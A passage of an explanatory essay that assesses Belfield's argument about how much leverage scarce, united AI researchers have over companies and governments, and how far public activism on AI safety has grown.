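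| The wider economy | Favourable, because demand for specialists exceeded supply | Companies offered a few researchers over $100 million each in 2025, while large technology companies had laid off many other staff |
| Commitment to collective action | Fairly strong | Nearly 5% of the workforce signed Google's 2018 letter, but only about 0.5% signed the 2026 one |

His evidence of commitment included a small British survey in which 16% of people working in AI had left a company over products they thought might harm society, compared with 5% of technology workers in general. But the survey measured willingness to leave, and people who resign one by one put less pressure on an employer than people who threaten to leave together.

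Belfield concluded that the chance to influence AI might shrink but would probably not disappear. This would depend mainly on whether talent stayed scarce and whether the community stayed united. Estimates of the number of AI specialists ranged from about 22,000 to 300,000, so nobody knew how scarce they were. More students were enrolling, but a doctorate takes four to six years, and demand might grow just as fast. New specialists might also feel less loyalty to one another than people who had met for years at the same small conferences. He did not consider that AI might learn to do part of the specialists' work, which would weaken their position even if the number of graduates did not rise.

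The pay offers of 2025 show that people at the very top of the profession were still scarce. OpenAI's crisis of 2023 is the best evidence that scarce and united employees can overrule the people formally in charge. But OpenAI's staff used that power to bring back Altman, and many of them stood to gain from a planned sale of their shares. Belfield explained how much power such workers had, but gave less reason to expect that they would always use it for safety or ethics.

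In an appendix he described military AI as a game with three players: the government, the companies' managers and their employees. If all three must agree before anything changes, employees can block a weapons project by refusing. This fits Google's decision in 2018, but the model leaves out rival suppliers. The government turned to them after Google withdrew from Maven and again after Anthropic's refusal in 2026, so neither refusal blocked its plans.

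In 2018 few of the groups tried to organise ordinary voters, who are much harder to replace than engineers. Waging Nonviolence's *Where is the AI safety movement?* argued in June 2025 that a mass movement still did not exist. The article, from the protest research group Social Change Lab, listed five things such a movement needs: shared grievances, a galvanising event, leaders with a compelling story, resources and a political opening. It found that grievances were scattered and that the public was more charmed by chatbots than afraid of them. Many people have since signed FLI's call to prohibit superintelligence, though signing takes far less commitment than the strikes and street protests the article described.
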